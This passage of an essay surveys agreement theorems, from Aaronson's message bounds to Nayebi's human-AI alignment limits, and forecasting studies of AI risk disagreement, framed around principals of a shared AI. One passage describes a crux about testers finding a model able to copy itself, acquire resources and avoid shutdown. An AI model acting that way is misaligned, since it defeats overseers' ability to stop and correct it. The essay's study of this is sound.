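Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds here, since both governments now expect about 70% of future reports to point to a programme. But they need to know whether the programme exists, and they can still disagree about that.

Both governments could have foreseen this. Before the first report, each is at least 99% sure that it will learn the truth and that the other will not. Reducing the 1% doubt to one in a million would delay the separation but not prevent it.

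The result depends on the probabilities the parties give to surprising levels of accuracy. In this example, each government thinks all levels outside its narrow range are equally likely. If their probabilities fell as steeply as in a normal distribution, a 70% share would still be far more likely with a programme than without one, and governments with little doubt would end up with similar beliefs. With distributions that fall more slowly, such as the Pareto, a large disagreement can remain however small the doubt.

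People can reasonably trust evidence less when it points too strongly one way. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that nuclear residue at three sites would suggest a secret weapons programme, while residue in every corner of the country would suggest a faulty instrument. An earlier paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), cites the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Experts had the same data, but those who believed Iraq had the weapons presumably dismissed contrary reports as biased. The paper also proves that when parties are unsure how to interpret the signals, there are always some pairs of priors from which shared evidence must move their beliefs further apart.

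If the two governments shared an AI that followed Critch's rule, it would give more weight to whichever government better predicted the reports. If the weights started equal, the suspicious government would have less than 0.2% of the weight after 400 reports, because it had expected the reports to be more accurate than they were. By then the two governments would forecast the next report almost identically, so the weights would barely change again. Their estimates of the probability that the programme existed would still be more than 30 percentage points apart.

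## How much conversation and computation agreement takes

Parties who share a prior will agree if they exchange estimates for long enough, but negotiators have limited time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved only that the exchange ends after finitely many steps. If each government's evidence consists of answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, and a conversation might narrow them down very slowly. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that the number of messages parties need for approximate agreement depends on how close they want to get, not on how much they know. He had begun the work suspecting that the length of the conversation required was a basic reason why honest people keep disagreeing.

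Aaronson's standard is (ε, δ)-agreement, which parties reach when their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 1/4, the estimates are within 25 percentage points of each other at least three times in four. Aaronson points out that the world would be a very different place if any two people could get even that close, after an hour's conversation, on the chance that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by 30 centimetres by 2100. The letters ε and δ have different meanings in the (δ, ε)-common knowledge of Pawlowitsch and colleagues.

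### Why disagreement runs out

Suppose Alice has just put the chance of an event at 0.5, and Bob will answer either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what he knows. To an onlooker who knows only the prior and the conversation so far, Bob's possible answers must average 0.5, Alice's figure, so the two answers are equally likely. The average of the squared estimates, however, rises from 0.5² = 0.25 for Alice to (0.3² + 0.7²) ÷ 2 = 0.29 for Bob. The increase of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between Alice's estimate and Bob's.

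This holds in general. If A is the estimate that Alice announces and B is Bob's estimate after he hears it, then, averaging over the prior,

mean of B² = mean of A² + mean of (B − A)²

If Alice and Bob haven't yet reached (ε, δ)-agreement, B and A differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, so the last term is more than δε². When Bob replies, the same equation applies with the roles reversed. Every message that leaves them short of agreement therefore raises the mean squared estimate by more than δε². But no estimate exceeds 1, so the mean squared estimate can't exceed 1 either. The parties must reach agreement after at most

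1/(δε²)

messages. For ε = δ = 1/4, this is 1 ÷ (1/4 × 1/16) = 64 messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, which means within 10 points nine times in ten, it is 1,000. Even these limits are generous. If the event's prior probability is p, the mean squared estimate starts no lower than p² and ends no higher than p. These are never more than 1/4 apart, so the same argument cuts the limits to 16 and 250 messages.

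The probability of 1 − δ comes from the parties' shared prior, so Aaronson's theorem shows that both can start the conversation expecting to agree, which adversaries usually don't. If that prior is badly wrong, they may be in a situation they thought unlikely and still be far apart after talking. Aaronson conjectures that guaranteeing closeness in every possible state would sometimes require the parties to exchange about as many bits as their evidence contains.

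### Saying less

An exact estimate may have infinitely many digits, so Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. It uses an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate, and each then says only whether their own is more than ε/4 above it, more than ε/4 below it, or in between. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but with a constant of 3,072, which Aaronson's proof doesn't try to keep small. For ε = δ = 1/4, the limit is nearly 200,000 messages.

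Agreement can also be slow when people exchange exact estimates. In one of Aaronson's examples, Alice and Bob have each tossed a long row of coins. They want to estimate a quantity that depends on Alice's first coin, on whether Bob's first coin matches it, on whether Alice's second coin matches Bob's first, and so on. Bob can infer Alice's first coin from her opening estimate and see whether his own first coin matches, so his estimate moves away from hers. Alice can then infer his first coin from his reply and compare it with her second, so her estimate moves away from his. Their estimates stay about 2ε apart throughout, and they need almost 1/ε² messages to agree.

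Alice and Bob could agree much sooner with what Aaronson calls an attenuated protocol. Each sends one message reporting their first few coins, with more random noise added to each successive coin, so that the first report is fairly reliable and the last is worthless. If δ is 1/2, about a dozen coins each are enough, however small ε is. The remaining gap consists of many small differences that tend to cancel out. They agree sooner because they have told each other less. Most of their evidence is still private, and they could disagree again if they went back to exchanging exact estimates.

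Some disagreements need a minimum amount of communication to resolve. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a number from a large range and want to estimate the average of the two. To agree within ε with probability 1 − δ, each must send roughly log₂((1 − δ)/ε) bits. To agree within one percentage point nine times in ten, each needs to send at least five bits. The general upper limit for the same target is 100,000 messages, and Aaronson left open how much a better protocol could narrow the gap.

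With more than two parties, the number of messages needed also depends on who talks to whom. Aaronson considers N parties who can send messages only to their neighbours in a network. If d is the largest number of links that a message has to cross between any two parties, every pair can reach (ε, δ)-agreement after a number of messages proportional to Nd²/(δε²). Ten governments in a ring, each talking to two neighbours, have a d of 5. If one of them acts as a hub for the others, d falls to 2, which reduces the bound to about a sixth. If all the pairs have to agree at the same time, δ must be replaced with δ/N², which makes the bound for ten governments a hundred times larger.

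### Agreement that breaks

Aaronson's theorem guarantees that the parties will agree at some step, but not that they will still agree at the next one. Aaronson warns that they may nearly agree for a long time and then "disagree violently". This possibility matters to principals who sign a contract as soon as they agree, though it seems fair to ignore it when counting the messages needed to reach agreement.

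*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which this happens. In one version, Alice and Bob each receive a whole number from 1 to 100. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and each equal pair is one and a half times as likely as each pair that is one apart. In every round, both players say at the same time whether they think the numbers are more likely to be the same or different.

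Suppose both hold 30. Alice knows that Bob holds 29, 30 or 31, with relative weights of 1, 1.5 and 1. The chance that their numbers are the same is 1.5 ÷ 3.5, or 43%, so she says "different". Bob reasons the same way, so they agree in the first round. A player who held 1 or 100 would have put the chance at 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, and said "same", so their answers rule out 1 and 100. In the second round, a player with 2 or 99 would be at the end of the remaining range and would say "same". The range keeps shrinking until the thirtieth round, when both players are at the end of it and switch to "same", after agreeing on the wrong answer for 29 rounds.

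The players could have found the answer with one bit each by saying whether their numbers were odd or even. Yet the number of rounds they need to reach permanent agreement grows in proportion to the number of values their numbers could take. Bedaywi and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Aaronson, because the players do agree within two rounds, even though that agreement doesn't last.

They call an agreement lasting when every party would choose the same action after any observation that public information has not ruled out. Further announcements of the best action then add no information. Alice and Bob failed this test in the nine-number dialogue, when Alice could still have given a different answer.

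Even a lasting agreement can be a poor one. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a random number from 0 to 99, and a safe opens to the last two digits of the sum. They earn slightly more for opening it if the combination is 00. Each knows only one number and thinks all hundred combinations are equally likely, so both propose 00. They would propose this whatever numbers they held, so their agreement is immediate and lasting. The combination 00 opens the safe only one time in a hundred, although Ben could open it every time if Ann read out her number.

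Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that two parties in lasting agreement get, on average, at least 2^(−b/2) of the value of the best result, if b bits of well-chosen conversation would be enough to reach that result and no outcome has a negative value. For a four-bit conversation, this is a quarter. The guarantee weakens as more parties share the evidence.

### When agreement lasts

Ann and Ben fail to open the safe because each number is useless without the other. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove that agreement is much more reliable in the opposite case, where the parties' pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two governments with cameras on the same road may be in roughly this position, because a second photograph of a convoy usually adds less than the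 first.

The theorem measures the value of evidence by how much it reduces the mean squared error of an estimate. The condition, called rectangle substitutes, is that Alice's evidence must not reduce the error more for someone who knows Bob's evidence than for someone who doesn't. This must hold at the start and after both of them learn anything that narrows down what each might have seen. Lehrer and Samet's example violates the condition, because its two firms could tell whether they were in the same position only by sharing their results. Learning one firm's result doesn't reduce an outsider's error, but it reduces the other firm's error from 1/4 to zero.

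Let e be a quarter of the mean squared gap between the parties' estimates. If the condition holds, the mean squared distance between each party's estimate and the one they would reach by pooling all their evidence is at most 10e^(1/3). Further conversation can only reduce this distance on average, so the condition, which is about the accuracy of agreement, also guarantees that the parties stay close to each other. If the evidence falls slightly short of the condition, the guarantee weakens by a matching amount.

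The guarantee is useful only when the parties' estimates are already extremely close. It puts them typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled estimate only when e is as small as one billionth, which means that their own estimates typically differ by about 0.006 of a percentage point. Real parties may do far better than this worst-case bound, but two governments that are 5 points apart can't conclude from the theorem that they have little left to learn.

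People can also disagree substantially when their probability estimates differ by only a small amount. Frongillo and colleagues consider two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and one in ten billion. These estimates are less than one percentage point apart, but one is a hundred million times the other, and a government might accept a dangerous automatic response at the lower estimate but not at the higher one. Frongillo and colleagues extend both Aaronson's theorem and their own to other measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

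### A track record in place of a prior

All these results assume that the parties reason as perfect Bayesians from a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a condition on the parties' track records. Its main example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two exchange forecasts until their forecasts are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

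The condition, called conversation calibration, requires each party's forecasts to be right on average, given its own forecast and the other party's last one. For the doctor to meet it, the outcome must occur in 40% of the cases in which the model forecast 30% in one round and the doctor replied 40% in the next. The doctor's forecast must likewise match the outcome's frequency for every other pair of forecasts in every round. The model must meet the same condition when it replies to the doctor. The forecasts needn't take account of everything else in the conversation.

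This is enough to reproduce Aaronson's argument. In the cases where the model forecast 30% and the doctor replied 40%, the doctor's mean squared error is lower than the model's by 0.1² = 0.01. Similarly, when the parties disagree by more than ε, the next forecast's mean squared error is lower by more than ε². If such disagreements remain in at least a fraction δ of all cases, each round lowers the overall error by more than δε², which can't go on indefinitely. Given enough cases, the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of them. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds, as in Aaronson's theorem.

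The parties can also exchange recommendations instead of forecasts. Each names the action that seems best by its own forecast, and they agree when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1. The bound doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes, while forecasting each of d outcomes separately would take d times as many rounds as a single forecast. But both parties must judge the actions by the same utility function, which in this example is the doctor's. Ann and Ben might share one when they discuss their boiler, but two rival governments would not.

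Collina and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. No algorithm can do this for the doctor, though the condition is much less demanding than perfect Bayesian reasoning. With n parties, each needs to speak no more often than with two. It is enough for one party to be calibrated towards each of the others, and for each of them to be calibrated towards that party.

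The method needs many similar cases with outcomes that both sides observe. Two governments that forecast troop sightings every month could build up such a record. They couldn't build one for whether a third country has a secret weapons programme, because that question arises once and may never have a public answer. Collina and colleagues prove a result for single conversations, with nearly the same bounds, but it requires two Bayesians with a correct common prior. Agreement on one-off questions, which may include the ones that principals most need to settle before signing, therefore still depends on the original assumption of a common prior.

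### Starting from different priors

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to do without a common prior even for single questions. In this framework, N parties, some of them people and some AI systems, must reach (ε, δ)-agreement on M separate questions, each with up to D possible states of the world. The parties know each other's information partitions but begin with their own priors. Nayebi's bound on the number of messages, up to a constant factor, is

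MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two parties and one question, the bound reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term, D, is for reaching a common prior, and the second is for running Aaronson's protocol once the parties have one. The second term has δ² where Aaronson's theorem has δ, so it could be smaller. If a state consists of the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, D is over a billion. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one depends on how much there is to know about the world.

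In Nayebi's protocol, the parties announce their estimates and rule out states, as in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's conversations. After every round, an algorithm checks whether a single prior could have produced the beliefs each party holds in each cell of its partition, which amounts to checking whether the parties still have an agreeable bet. If such a prior exists, they adopt it and continue with Aaronson's protocol. No party has to change its mind to adopt the prior, because it fits the beliefs they already have.

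The parties therefore have to reach agreement through their announcements alone. Nayebi argues that as long as they disagree, one of them will soon hear a surprising message and split a cell of their partition. A party can split a partition of D states at most D − 1 times before each cell contains a single state. If every party reaches that point, they all know the true state, and any prior is consistent with their beliefs.

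This argument doesn't seem to cover Alice and Bob's disagreement about the cake. Suppose neither has any private evidence, and each knows the other's prior. When Alice announces 90% and Bob announces 10%, neither learns anything new, so neither can rule out red or green. Their partitions stay the same, no single prior fits them both, and the algorithm continues forever. Nayebi's bound therefore doesn't show that conversation can remove a difference in priors once the parties have no evidence left to reveal, which is the position of principals whose disagreement has settled.

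Where the bound does apply, it grows quickly. Going from two parties to ten multiplies its first part by 25 and its second by about 78,000. Going from one question to ten multiplies them by 10 and 1,000. These figures assume that the network is a ring, the least convenient kind, and that all the parties must agree on all the questions at once. Nayebi also proves that in some cases any protocol needs at least about MN² × log(1/ε) bits, and that for one broad class of protocols the minimum rises with D and with the distance between the parties' priors as well. Nayebi concludes that people can't expect AI systems to agree with them about every human value, and should choose a small set of objectives on which agreement matters most.

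The table compares the main results. Where it says "about", the bound leaves out a constant factor.

| Result | Assumptions | Messages or rounds | Does agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, two parties | Common prior, known partitions | At most 1/(δε²) | Not necessarily |
| Aaronson, N parties | The same, on a connected network | About Nd²/(δε²) | Not necessarily |
| Frongillo and colleagues | Common prior, evidence that meets the substitutes condition | About 1/e to bring the mean squared gap down to 4e | Yes, approximately |
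| Collina and colleagues, forecasts | Conversation calibration, many cases with observed outcomes | At most 1/(ε²δ), in all but a fraction δ of cases | No guarantee; each conversation stops at agreement |
| Collina and colleagues, actions | A version of the same condition for actions, one utility function | At most 1/(εδ), in all but a fraction δ of cases | No guarantee; each conversation stops at agreement |
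| Nayebi, two parties, one question | Different priors, known partitions | About D + 1/(ε²δ²) | Not necessarily |
| Bedaywi and colleagues, lasting agreement | Common prior, one shared goal | In some cases, proportional to the number of possible observations | Yes, but possibly on a poor action |

### Working out what to say

A short conversation helps little if the parties need billions of years to work out each message. To reply to Bob as a perfect Bayesian would, Alice has to consider every state she thinks possible, what Bob would know in each, what he would then think she knew, and so on.

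Aaronson shows how parties with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians. They only need to evaluate the quantity in any given state and draw random samples of the states that either of them might consider possible. Alice samples some states, then samples what Bob would consider possible in each, and continues for as many layers as there will be messages. Her estimates will contain small errors, which both parties hide by adding a little random noise to every message. They still agree within 2/(δε²) messages. A referee with unlimited computing power who saw all their evidence and the whole conversation could hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians.

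The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the parties know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 1/2, meaning the parties need only be within 50 percentage points of each other half the time, the calculation takes more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, compared with roughly 2²⁶⁵ atoms in the universe. Aaronson expects that better methods could reduce this greatly. The procedure draws states at random and keeps the few that fit the conversation so far, whereas real people can probably directly think of states that fit.

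Nayebi's generalisation of the procedure takes even more steps. For two parties who already share a prior and have the same loose target, the upper limit is a number with about 19 trillion digits. Without a common prior, the limit also grows exponentially with the number of states. These are upper limits for one kind of procedure, so they don't prove that agreement is this hard. But Nayebi also proves a lower limit for procedures that rely on blind sampling. If two parties' priors differ only slightly, by an amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before they can send the first message. Two governments that disagree only about a one-in-a-million disaster might have to draw about a million samples before the disaster appeared in one of them.

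Parties who want the same thing can avoid much of this by planning their conversation around the decision instead of trying to agree on estimates. Given a full description of the problem, an algorithm by Bedaywi and colleagues sorts each party's possible observations into a small number of categories. Each party then names the category its own observation falls into, which is enough to choose an action nearly as good as the best short conversation would allow. The length of the messages doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it grows exponentially with the length of that best conversation. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm for finding perfect protocols can avoid such growth in general, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They assume that all parties receive the same reward. Two governments bargaining over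 a shared AI receive different rewards, so each may have a reason to name the wrong category.

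## What informed people do after exchanging beliefs

Aaronson imagined two people getting within 25 percentage points of each other after an hour's conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has twice paid well-informed people to exchange estimates and arguments about AI for months, and both times the two sides were still far apart at the end. These studies are the closest trial so far of what the principals of a shared AI would have to do before signing. The participants weren't dividing up control of anything, so they had less reason to hide their beliefs than two rival governments would.

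### Four months of argument for prizes

The first study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the word only for people who finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who later excelled in a public tournament.

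The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, says they expected discussion and team competition for cash prizes to bring the two groups closer to agreement. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

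The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance, about an eighth as much. For extinction from any cause, the experts' figure was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, Karger said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

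The two groups agreed much more about the near future of AI. One of their larger differences was over when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts expected this in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The two governments with 400 inspection reports similarly agreed about the next report but not about the weapons programme.

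Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can check a forecast for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Different priors could also produce this pattern. There is plenty of evidence about next year's AI systems and very little about 2100, so a person's starting assumptions influence the distant forecast more.

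### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the results thought the superforecasters were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a few months while also working on a dozen other questions. So the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

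The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

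Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid them by the hour. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group. On each call, the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays on the dangers of AI, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists.

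All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
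| Sceptics | Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned | Range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but little of that change came from the conversation. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously than they expected after OpenAI released GPT-4, just before the study. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

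A standard of 25 percentage points is also very weak here, since the two groups' medians were already that close before anyone had spoken. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Principals deciding whether an AI may shut down a power grid to prevent a disaster would care about that ratio.

The result is hard to reconcile with a common prior. If a sceptic and a concerned participant had shared a prior, and the concerned participant had announced 25%, an onlooker should have expected the sceptic's next estimate to be 25% on average. In fact, anyone could have predicted that it would stay below a few per cent. Cowen and Hanson would call this disagreement dishonest. The study can't show how common such stalemates are, because the organisers chose 22 people known to disagree strongly. But they also chose people for being collaborative,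 and gave them more help than most negotiators get.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Concerned participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Sceptics could explain the concerned group's arguments that AI was improving faster than expected and that nobody knew how to make advanced systems pursue the goals people intend. Rosenberg and colleagues grant that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarise an argument.

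### What they disagreed about

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the long-term risk. For the 33 most promising, most of which would have an answer by 2030, the organisers had everyone estimate how likely the event in question was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance of happening by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. For one typical pair, learning the answer would narrow the expected gap from 22.7 points to 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried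 if no such finding appeared.

The sceptics expected to change their minds very little, but this isn't a sign of stubbornness. A Bayesian's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting the risk at 1% or above, because those cases alone would bring the average above 0.1%.

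The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

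The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the median concerned participant expected by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought robots would lag behind, a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

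Much of this disagreement comes from how each side reasons about anything unfamiliar. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group began from the many large animals that died out when humans arrived. One participant pointed out that sceptics tend to list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same for the steps that lead to survival. Suppose both lists have five steps, each with a probability of one half. Even if they know the same things about AI, the sceptic will conclude that extinction has about a 3% chance, and the concerned person will conclude that survival does.

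They also disagreed about what future evidence would mean. The organisers asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said it would be higher, eight said lower, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. The concerned group was split six to five. So two principals could see the same growth and revise their estimates of the risk in opposite directions, even if they had been on the same side of the original argument.

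### When the forecasts came due

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, and the superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well overall. Its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, adds that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. People who were accurate in the short run were neither more nor less worried about long-run risks than others. A sceptic and a concerned participant could therefore both study the scores and find no reason to change their views on extinction risk.

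The institute has since set up a larger panel, which answers regular surveys and includes leading AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May of that year. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. Its definition required a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both thought it 80% likely that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did happen by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

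The three-year gap is hard to compare with the 405 years that separated the sceptics from the concerned group in 2023. The earlier question was about AI replacing humans as the main force in the world, while this one is only about what AI can do, on which the earlier groups had also nearly agreed. The institute also hadn't chosen the new panel for its disagreements. And two groups' medians can be close even when their members' individual forecasts are far apart.

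A question that the panel answered twice gives better evidence of movement. In 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved, but both means rose, which suggests that the groups were responding to events rather than persuading each other.

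AI progress has continued to surprise most people. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

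Todd, a writer on AI who had made similar forecasts, chose which forecasts to score, so the ranking is less reliable than one from a tournament. It is harder to dismiss the fact that the errors ran in the same direction. If principals had signed a contract in early 2025 because their forecasts of AI progress agreed, they would have agreed on something false. Some of the error came from faulty reasoning, not missing facts. Todd admits overlooking that, on a steady trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and reports forecasting better after noticing this.

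### Changing a stranger's mind

Online forums offer much larger samples of disagreement, though the people are less expert. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the reply a badge called a delta. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied 3,051 posts with about 293,000 comments, from a collection that other researchers released in 2016.

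Freeborn and colleagues asked two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 to read part of each discussion and forecast whether the poster would award a delta. Even after rescaling, these forecasts were slightly worse than using the average rate. The researchers then had a language model label the strategies in each reply, from a list of ten, and tested which strategies were associated with a change of view. A positive coefficient in the table means that a delta was more likely when a reply used that strategy.

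| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

The other five strategies, including appeals to authority and to emotion, had no clear effect. A concession can itself be evidence, because it suggests that the speaker is weighing both sides fairly, though an ideal Bayesian who already trusted the speaker would care about the evidence in a reply and not its tone. Freeborn and colleagues similarly suggest that concessions and empathy bring people's background beliefs closer, so that later facts affect them in the same way.

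The data can't confirm this. A reply may concede a point because its writer already half agrees with the poster, in which case the poster's view needs to change less. A language model assigned most of the labels, and it may count a passing mention of data as "evidence". The forum also attracts people who want to hear the other side, and a delta doesn't show how much the poster's view changed, only that it did.

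Freeborn and colleagues open with a case of polarisation, though their study doesn't measure it. In September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified before a US Senate committee about her accusation against him. Before the hearing, pollsters found that 32% of the public believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Afterwards the figures were 45%, 33% and 22%, and about three quarters of each main party's supporters believed the witness their party favoured. Freeborn has proved elsewhere that rational people who start with different background beliefs can divide like this even if they agree about how reliable the evidence is.

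### Laboratory tests with a known prior

None of these studies can show what the participants' priors were. In a laboratory, researchers can set the prior by telling everyone how an urn was filled or how a coin was weighted.

In 1990, Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page published a test of the process that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had described. Each participant received private information about an unknown state and reported an estimate. The experimenters then announced a statistic that summarised everyone's reports, and the participants estimated again. Perfect Bayesians would eventually have pooled all their information. The participants revised their estimates roughly as the theory predicts, but they learned less from each announcement than they could have and pooled only part of what they knew.

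One reason may be that people give too little weight to what others think. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people who answered factual questions and then saw someone else's answer favoured their own when revising. They were also quicker to lose faith in an adviser than to gain it. This habit leaves people further apart than they should be, but it needn't make them much less accurate. If two people's errors are independent and equally large, averaging their answers halves the mean squared error, and giving 70% of the weight to one's own answer still cuts it by 42%.

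In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 experiments in which people could see others' choices and a private signal of their own. To earn the most, a player should have gone against the signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one. A player whose signal had a 60% chance of being wrong, given everything they could see, would typically still follow it.

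John Conlon and colleagues ran experiments in Chennai, India, in which people guessed the mix of colours in an urn. Participants responded much less to balls a teammate had drawn than to balls they had drawn themselves. They did so even when the experimenter told them exactly what the teammate had drawn, and even when they watched the draw, which ruled out distrust and poor communication as the cause. In a related experiment with married couples, wives gave their husbands' draws as much weight as their own, while husbands gave their wives' draws less than half as much. Ann and Ben could therefore have a common prior, tell each other everything and still disagree about their boiler, if one of them gives less weight to the other's evidence.

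### Settled, or only stuck

The studies suggest four reasons why people's beliefs don't converge. Only the first can produce a settled disagreement, so the four have different implications for the design of a jointly directed AI.

| Explanation | Kind of disagreement | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors or models of the world | Settled, once the parties have shared their evidence and know that this is why they differ | Each can predict what the other will conclude from new evidence |
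| Distrust of the other's reasoning | Stable for now, but moving if a party's reputation changes | Each would follow its own side's experts but not the other's |
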